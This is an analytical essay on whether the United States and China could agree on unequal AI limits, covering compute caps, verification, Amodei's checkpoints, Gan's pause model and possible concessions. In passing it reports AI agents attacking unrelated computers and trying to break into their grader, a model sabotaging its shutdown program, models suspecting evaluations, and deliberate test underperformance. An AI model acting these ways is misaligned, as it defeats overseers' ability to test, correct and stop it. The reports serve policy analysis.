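Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Suppose both countries keep improving at the same speed and agree to a cap that American companies will reach in three months. Chinese companies would reach it in ten. The same cap would therefore stop American progress seven months before it limited China's, and the American lead would disappear in that time. A higher cap would only delay this, since the gap would still close seven months after American companies stopped.

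ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. Besides training on the outputs of American models, they save time by buying datasets months later at a fraction of the price and by copying methods that have already worked. Without these shortcuts, they would be about twice as far behind. This is a good argument against the fear that China would pull far ahead if America paused alone. It is less relevant to a shared cap, because American companies would already know how to reach the capped level, and Chinese companies could still follow them.

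How far a limit would set the leader back also depends on what its companies have to stop doing. If they kept training but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on release would therefore set the leader back much less than a limit on training, but the most dangerous models would still exist inside its companies.

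Negotiators would also struggle to set a cap below what the leader can already do. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the two countries destroy their missiles. But even a very large AI model fits on a few hard drives, so a company could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors could still check that nobody was running the model on thousands of chips, but they could not confirm that it was gone. A capability cap would therefore probably have to be a freeze or a limit on future models instead of a cut.

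Narrow caps would hurt the leader less than general ones. An American company can stop its models from helping with biological weapons and still lead in science and software. Other dangerous abilities are harder to separate from useful ones. ChinaTalk points out that a model that can program without supervision can also help to build its own successor, and that writing software to break into computers is ordinary programming with a different target. A cap on either ability would therefore restrict programming, which is one of the most valuable things the leader sells.

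### How efficiency loosens a compute limit

Compute is easier to measure than capability, but the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure covers the cost of running a model and partly reflects cheaper chips, so it probably overstates how much more developers can get from a fixed amount of training compute. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability is a better guide, and it falls by about two-thirds a year. The table applies both rates to a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

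| Years after the deal | Equivalent at today's efficiency, threefold yearly gain | Equivalent at today's efficiency, 13-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

The treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP would also loosen. In a little over four years at the threefold rate, or less than two at the 13-fold rate, a run of that size would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today.

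Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on how fast efficiency was improving. Scher and colleagues would rely instead on their treaty's research restrictions, which inspectors would check partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The restrictions would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop a new method without a large facility. They would also matter to the follower. American companies probably make more of the discoveries because they have more compute for experiments, but the discoveries spread through papers, conversations and staff. Under a common compute limit, an American improvement would therefore tend to raise the capability of both countries.

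An alternative to capping only the leader is to limit the riskiest activity, as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) suggests. Governments would decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move staff and computers from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. One of the paper's criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, as a cap on the leader alone would.

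Regulators can also use compute to choose which models to test, and then decide what to do with those models based on the results, as Transformer argued they should. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took this approach in June 2026 when it proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Quartz, 2026). If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with about a ninth of that amount could be just as capable two years later and escape the tests. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, but if they set it too high, they would fail to test a model rather than fail to ban one.

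### Testing a rival's model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties in testing another country's model. Inspectors have to know they are testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets during the test, and the test has to work.

Engineers have a partial answer to the first two. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only code both sides have approved. The owner could load its model there, and the inspector could load the test without revealing the questions. Software would then check that the tested model matches the one in the owner's products, so the owner could not submit a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand tampering by a determined government. The check also covers only models the inspectors know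 about.

The third difficulty has grown since they wrote. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so a good result is less reassuring. The 96% figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior, and it comes from tests of conduct, not ability.

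A related problem with a capability cap is that the owner may want the model to do badly on tests. A government could train its model to fail questions about cyberattacks whenever they looked like a test. Inspectors who saw the model succeed would know that it had the ability, but a failure could mean that it lacked the ability, had been trained to hide it, or needed better instructions. The 1922 limit of 16 inches on battleship guns was much easier to apply because a gun's size was the same whoever measured it.

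### Amodei's checkpoints

The most prominent proposal for capability limits in 2026 came from the chief executive of Anthropic, which had recently abandoned a stricter rule. The company had promised to stop training if its models passed a set threshold and it could not be certain they were safe. No other company had signed the pledge, so it would not have bound a competitor that reached the threshold first. Anthropic dropped it partly because it made no sense to make one-sided promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", as one executive put it in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

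In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress across the industry, partly because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so they could examine the training process as well as the finished model. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, and their governments would seek coordination with China. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities.

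Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) rejected a full pause but outlined a law under which regulators would block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but offers no values for them. Without values, nobody can tell whether the first threshold would stop an existing model or one that is years away.

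The outline does give a number for a related rule, which would bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, losing all AI help for 90 days would set a company back by about 45 days, and losing it for 14 days would set it back by a week. The actual delay would be shorter because older models could still help. A leader seven months ahead could therefore go through four 90-day waits alone without losing its whole lead, although each would cause a longer delay if AI came to do more of the research.

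The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, argues that the checkpoints, which would require certificates for dangerous capabilities, would freeze companies in their present order. If companies can pass a checkpoint by spending more on safety, the leader will probably pass first and stay ahead. But if nobody knows how to make the model safe, the checkpoint acts as a cap and the follower catches up. Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

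### China's guidance and binding rules

China has named many of the same dangers but regulates at a different point. The table summarises the differences, which the technology analyst Poe Zhao discussed in an interview with the Indian Express.

| | Amodei's proposal | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | China's Interim Measures for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None yet | Guidance | Binding |
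| When it applies | A model shows a specified dangerous capability | Throughout development, including training | A company offers a service to the public in mainland China |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators inside the company | Mainly the developer | Regulators, who can inspect training data and algorithms |

The Chinese guidance covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to watch a model's training. China's binding rules give regulators real powers, but only over companies that offer a public service. A Chinese company that used a powerful model only internally, to develop the next one, might so fall outside those rules. Amodei's waiting period addresses that situation. A joint checkpoint would require China to extend its binding rules to internal models and the United States to turn Amodei's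 proposal into law.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would begin an agreement with China with pre-release tests and a ban on AI help for biological weapons. A shared speed limit on self-improvement could come later. Amodei compares that limit with SALT, but the New Indian Express article objects that satellites could count missiles, while nobody has an instrument for measuring self-improvement from outside. Embedded evaluators might measure it from inside, but the article argues that, unlike bank examiners, who work for the regulator, these evaluators are invited and contracted by the company they examine. A rival government would have even less reason to rely on them.

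### Inspecting the leader more

Two countries could also agree on different duties instead of a common cap. The simplest difference would be in how often each is inspected. If the United States had 80% of the world's AI chips and China 8%, the shares Plan A assumes before its deal, inspectors who divided their visits in proportion to chips would make ten visits in America for every one in China. This would treat each chip equally and put most of the checking where the largest training runs could take place. American export controls have the same effect. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate.

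Inspecting only the leader would be much riskier. It might make sense if the follower were years from a dangerous threshold, but with a gap of seven months, an uninspected follower could pass it before anyone outside noticed.

Inspecting software also gives away more than inspecting missiles. An inspector could not take a missile home, and a rival that learned how it worked would still have needed a factory to build one. An evaluator with an employee's access could pass on a training method for a rival to use in its next run, or help to steal the model. The more the inspections fall on the leader, the more this knowledge flows to the follower. Companies already worry about such leaks with evaluators they have chosen. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

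Some methods would reveal less. Companies could keep a log of what their chips had done, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the work in a data centre that both countries trusted. Or engineers could restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the links between groups would be too slow for the groups to train a model together efficiently, though fast enough to answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought that restricting connections would need only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they studied needed years of development.

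### Rewards for holding back

A follower may want something in return for stopping short of the leader's level, as the NPT offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The leader could offer access to its older models. This could be valuable to a country with no advanced AI companies, but China's companies are only about seven months behind America's, so an American model older than that would add little to what they had already built. Developers also publish many capable models for anyone to download, which makes the offer less valuable to other countries too.

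The form of access matters as much as the age of the model. If the leader handed over the model file, the follower could retrain the model for other purposes, and the reward would work only once because the leader could not take the file back if the follower broke the agreement. If the leader instead kept the model on its own computers and gave the follower remote access, it could end the service at any time, but the follower could train its own model on the answers. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections cut the data such campaigns collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them.

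Offering money or computing capacity avoids the copying problem. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A leader could also pay followers a share of its AI profits. The leader could stop paying if followers cheated, and followers could resume development if the payments stopped, although they would have lost time by then.

The payment a follower would demand for stopping depends on what it expects to gain or lose by continuing. Suppose the leader has paused, and a follower that continued would have to spend 5 for an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. It would want a payment of at least 45 to stop. If it also saw a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that it valued at minus 100, it would accept 30. If it valued the catastrophe at minus 300, it would need no payment. Similarly, in a researchers' model described in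 The New Indian Express, a follower stops sprinting past a paused leader when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when it has fewer chips. Evidence about the danger might therefore produce more restraint than a share of the profits would, and the leader would lose nothing if the follower copied that evidence.

### States outside the agreement

An agreement between only the United States and China would help for only a limited time. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country or company would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose that members attract other countries with benefits, put pressure on the rest through sanctions, visa bans and controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort. Countries that are behind could see this as a way to keep them behind. The New Indian Express article, which is written from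 India's viewpoint and places India third, observes that every tool for slowing China would also slow India.

Chip controls would make it hard for outsiders to train a leading model, but running one that somebody else had trained would be much easier. A country with a copy of the model and a modest number of chips could avoid the expense of training. Under the NPT, a state that gave away a bomb would have one fewer, whereas a developer that publishes a model can still use it. Zhao points out that the developer then has little power to control or withdraw the copies.

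For rules on outsiders to work, members would therefore first have to stop publishing models above the agreed threshold and protect the model files from theft, perhaps by keeping each model inside one closely monitored data centre, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A ban on publishing would affect China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Current Chinese rules might not stop such releases, because publishing a model does not clearly count as offering a service to the public.

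## Whether the United States and China would accept unequal AI limits

Almost any joint limit on AI, including a ban on publishing powerful models, would need China's consent. So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

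Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, called the new channel an important breakthrough. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

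Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this promise. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

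None of this limits how much compute either country may have or how capable its models may become. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel also have no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline came nine years before the SALT freeze and did not commit either government to accept limits later.

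### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a much more demanding agreement. Both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development. The follower starts six months behind the leader. About 81% of its initial progress comes from what it picks up from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it slows down and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the secret programme and respond.

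The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. When both countries have the same values, the condition is

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

C is what a country expects if both pause, R is what it expects if both race, and T is what it expects if it cheats and the other country does not find out in time. The response window, w, is the number of months the other country has to find out, and η is the price of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that would deter cheating, and the right side is the most a country would pay for.

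In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the technology is worth another 4. In a race each would expect half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing costs 0.8. The three values are therefore:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

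With monitoring priced at 27, the condition holds as long as the window is at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. In the example it doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.9 months, and from then on neither country would pay for enough monitoring. The table shows how far that date moves when one assumption changes.

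| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
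| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

A follower with equal compute would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so the window would be too short from the first day. This is a problem for plans that offer the follower a growing share of compute. Plan A would cut the American compute advantage from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, and much of that cut would come before its five-year pause. China might not consent without a more equal ratio, but that ratio would also leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated. Cheaper monitoring could make up for this. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would need a window of only about three and a half months, so even rivals with equal compute could start a pause.

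In the 55% case, compensation might make the pause last longer. If the leader would do slightly better in a race, the follower's gain from pausing falls from 1.5 to 1.44, while the leader's rises to 1.56. The follower then has more reason to cheat. If the leader transferred 0.06 to the follower on condition that both complied, each would gain 1.5, and by the same formula the pause could last until about month 15 instead of month 10.8.

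Matched safety research works similarly. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a pause by about a third, which makes pausing more attractive to both sides without making cheating more attractive.

All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and takes the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model also counts a follower as having won once it passes the paused leader, even though, in the same calculation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The model leaves out the security risk of inspections that Coe and Vaynman stress, so real governments might agree to less monitoring than the example suggests.

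At the minimum level of monitoring in the example, a country would also have only a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time. That is enough if governments go by average outcomes, as Gan assumes. If they wanted even a 50% chance, the monitoring would cost slightly more than they would pay on the first day.

More pessimistic risk estimates narrow the range of dates further. In Gan's underlying scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a three-year pause. At those risks, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower.

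Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The model is more useful for showing that a capability gap can stay the same while the time to respond shrinks. In the model, this happens only because compute grows, so a pause that also froze compute would keep the response time at 12 months.

### Which side would want a deal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. In Plan A that party is China, which fears that the American lead will keep growing. The reviewer 1a3orn doubts that China sees itself as falling behind. China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, drones and electricity, and the American lead in AI is only about eight months. Even if such a lead would bring dominance, Chinese leaders might not realise this in time to accept such an intrusive agreement.

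Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine the case that China would want a deal, but replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want one. The reply works if the two governments agree on who is falling behind. If each expects to win, no ratio will satisfy both. Public statements suggest that this may be the case now. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "We're leading in AI by a lot". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

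Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected new American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Such statements are partly for show, since neither government would gain by announcing that it was losing. But they make it harder for a leader to explain at home why the country should accept a lower limit.

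Chinese scholars also worry about the opposite, that the United States would use a deal to stay ahead. Wu Xinbo, head of Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, warned in September that Washington might be proposing talks as another way to delay China's progress, according to World Journal's *中美博弈新戰場／中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展*. He said China "must be very careful" and saw no sign that the United States meant to slow down. But he also thought the two countries should consider drawing up rules, because together they have about 90% of the world's AI capability. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

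Wu's position is compatible with a deal in which the United States visibly restrains itself before China does, or at the same time. A freeze at today's levels of compute would not qualify, because it would look to Beijing much like the delay Wu warned about.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States should start by widening its AI lead over China, and that tighter export controls and measures against copying could "lock in a 12-24 month lead." The company supports talks with China on safety but believes they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. In a close race, it argues, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. By September its chief executive was also calling for slower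 progress and for coordination with China.

Gan's model gives the argument some support. If the follower learned from the leader at half the rate, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12, which would leave more time to detect cheating. But a longer lead would probably increase the share of control the leader could expect to win in a race. If that share is 60%, the pause fails after month 2.9 because the follower gains too little from it. A larger lead could therefore make an agreement easier to monitor but harder for China to accept.

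The two sides' optimism may not last, because they disagree partly about how many chips China can make, and the next few years of production should narrow that disagreement. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese officials would have more reason to settle for a lower ceiling soon if they came to accept such figures, while Washington would have more reason to settle if Chinese factories improved much faster than American analysts expect.

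### Whether limits would help China catch up

Some Americans oppose joint limits because they expect China to benefit more. Forethought supports much of Plan A but raises this worry about it. Under the plan, China would gain on the United States in compute, and it would catch up in methods because companies would have to publish their algorithms. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would start from a much stronger position than it has today. Even if the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, China would keep what it had learned.

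Forethought is more worried about the compute that would accumulate in both countries. In Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's own forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 and less than a day if it broke down in 2040, which would give other governments almost no time to react.

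The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat, and points out that nuclear deterrence, by contrast, works by making governments afraid to strike. 1a3orn worries that a government might carry out the threat for unrelated reasons. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips.

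Forethought would rather stop the growth of hardware first and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would also stop the clock in Gan's model. The main drawback is that improving AI through software is probably less safe than building larger models, whose reasoning developers can more easily read. Advances in software are also more likely to leak to secret projects. Forethought still leans towards limiting hardware first because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies already relied on. It also judges that Plan A would reduce the danger of AI escaping human control much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance.

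The R Street Institute supports talks and hotlines but objects to any formal limits. It argues that if Washington restrains its companies, other countries can catch up with or overtake them. It cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, after which the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme while other members complied. That is a serious warning, but the convention had no inspectors, so it is limited evidence about a treaty that has them. The institute's other example, Japan's exit from the naval treaties, is weaker, because Japan gave two years' notice and the United States soon outbuilt it.

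In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would cheat on a treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft both a legal document and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to unilaterally deny China chips, tools and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

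Dodge and Hochberg's point about models is a strong argument against limits on use, but a weaker one against limits on the number of chips or the size of training runs. A treaty would also rely on inspectors in China, not on Chinese courts. Their evidence that chips are smuggled and that Chinese customers rent banned ones through cloud services is a problem for their own policy too. They accept estimates that Western control over chipmaking will last five to ten years. If those estimates are right, this control will lose its value as a bargaining advantage, so the United States has a reason to consider trading it while China still wants the blocked technology.

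The two sides also disagree about the main danger. Going as fast as possible makes more sense if the worst outcome is that China wins than if the winner might lose control of its own AI. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model that wasn't explicitly told to allow shutdown sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. They conclude that the technology must not spread to adversaries, but the model in the experiment was American.

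### What each side could offer

Under a ceiling that preserved part of the American lead, China would have to accept the lower limit and would probably want concessions in return. The United States might also want concessions for letting China's share grow. The table lists the most likely ones.

| Concession | Who would give it | Who would benefit | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
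| Licences to buy AI chips | United States | Chinese AI companies | Future sales only |
| Remote use of chips in other countries | United States | Chinese AI companies | Yes, almost at once |
| Chipmaking machines | United States and its allies | Chinese chip factories | Partly, by ending maintenance |
| Reliable supplies of rare earths | China | American manufacturers | Yes, though buyers can stockpile |
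| Lower tariffs | Both | Exporters in both countries | Yes |
| Access for inspectors | Both | Both governments | Future visits, but not what inspectors have learned |

Chips have become less valuable to China, though they still seem the natural thing for the United States to offer in exchange. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies were ordering few, according to The Straits Times. China might value chipmaking machines more, because they would help it produce its own chips. That would also make them a much larger concession, which the United States could not fully reverse.

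Any chips the United States sold China in exchange for accepting a ceiling would also have to fit under that ceiling. If the United States has roughly 12 million H100 equivalents and China has 1.2 million, a 5 to 1 ratio with the American total frozen would let China add another 1.2 million. If the United States promised to supply half of that, China would reach its ceiling sooner, and American officials would know where 600,000 of the new chips had come from. But if China later broke the agreement, it would keep the chips already delivered.

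Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons, and China produces most of the world's supply. In October 2025 China agreed to suspend new restrictions on rare-earth exports for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The deal shows that the two governments can trade access to rare earths for looser technology controls, although each was only suspending a measure it had recently imposed, and neither accepted a limit on its own AI.

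Tariff cuts would be easier to negotiate but probably too small to offset unequal AI limits by themselves. At the September summit, the United States and China agreed on better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times. Removing a 20% tariff on those goods would save importers in each country about $6 billion a year. Frudd reports that Trump has said he would accept reasonable rules on AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

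Inspection rights are worth more than a single item in a trade, because every other limit depends on them. Both governments would find them hard to offer. American companies would fear losing trade secrets, and Chinese officials might fear that a list of their data centres would help the United States tighten its export controls or choose targets in a war. The United States could promise not to use inspection data for export controls, but China would have little way to check whether it kept that promise.

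Safety research would be one of the easier things for the United States and China to share. Sharing it could make AI in both countries less dangerous, and in Gan's example it extends the pause by more than six months. Some methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful to a company or an army, so the two governments would still have to decide which ones to exchange.

A package of several concessions could bring in more support at home, but a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could then end the AI limits in more ways. Benefits that either side can withdraw in a day would help enforce the deal, but they would also leave each country exposed if the other changed its mind, as Iran was when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018.

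### How the limits would change or end

1a3orn's most practical objection to Plan A is that it has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The president calls Xi, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees. 1a3orn doubts that either country would let its rival hold its data centres hostage without knowing how they would settle such disputes. Beijing would probably reject any voting rule that suited Washington, and vice versa. Kokotajlo replied that the planners had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that handling disputes case by case would still be better than no agreement.

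Governments would also want to know when the limits would loosen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. The terms mostly explain how a country may leave early. The lack of such conditions matters more for AI, because governments that expect large economic benefits from it will be reluctant to give them up indefinitely.

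Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit training compute, and assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to deal with AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would have to agree on the conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

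A member could also withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because no one has built a leading data centre faster than that. The clause is mainly meant for when a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and Finke would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so.

Deferring the conditions would let the two governments sign before they agreed on what makes AI safe. But if training efficiency kept tripling every year, a fixed compute limit would in effect be about 240 times looser by the end of the five-year term. Finke acknowledges that such a limit would not stop AI from improving.

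Because the end date is fixed, companies that expected the agreement to lapse could also collect chips and plan large training runs in advance. An extension would need both countries' consent, so a country that expected to do better without limits could refuse. Under unequal ceilings, China might refuse if its factories had improved enough by then to take it past the lower ceiling.

More frequent reviews would reduce these problems without removing them. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls by about a month and a half every six months, so negotiators who met twice a year could adjust monitoring as it shrank. But they would have twice as many chances to reopen the argument over the ratio.
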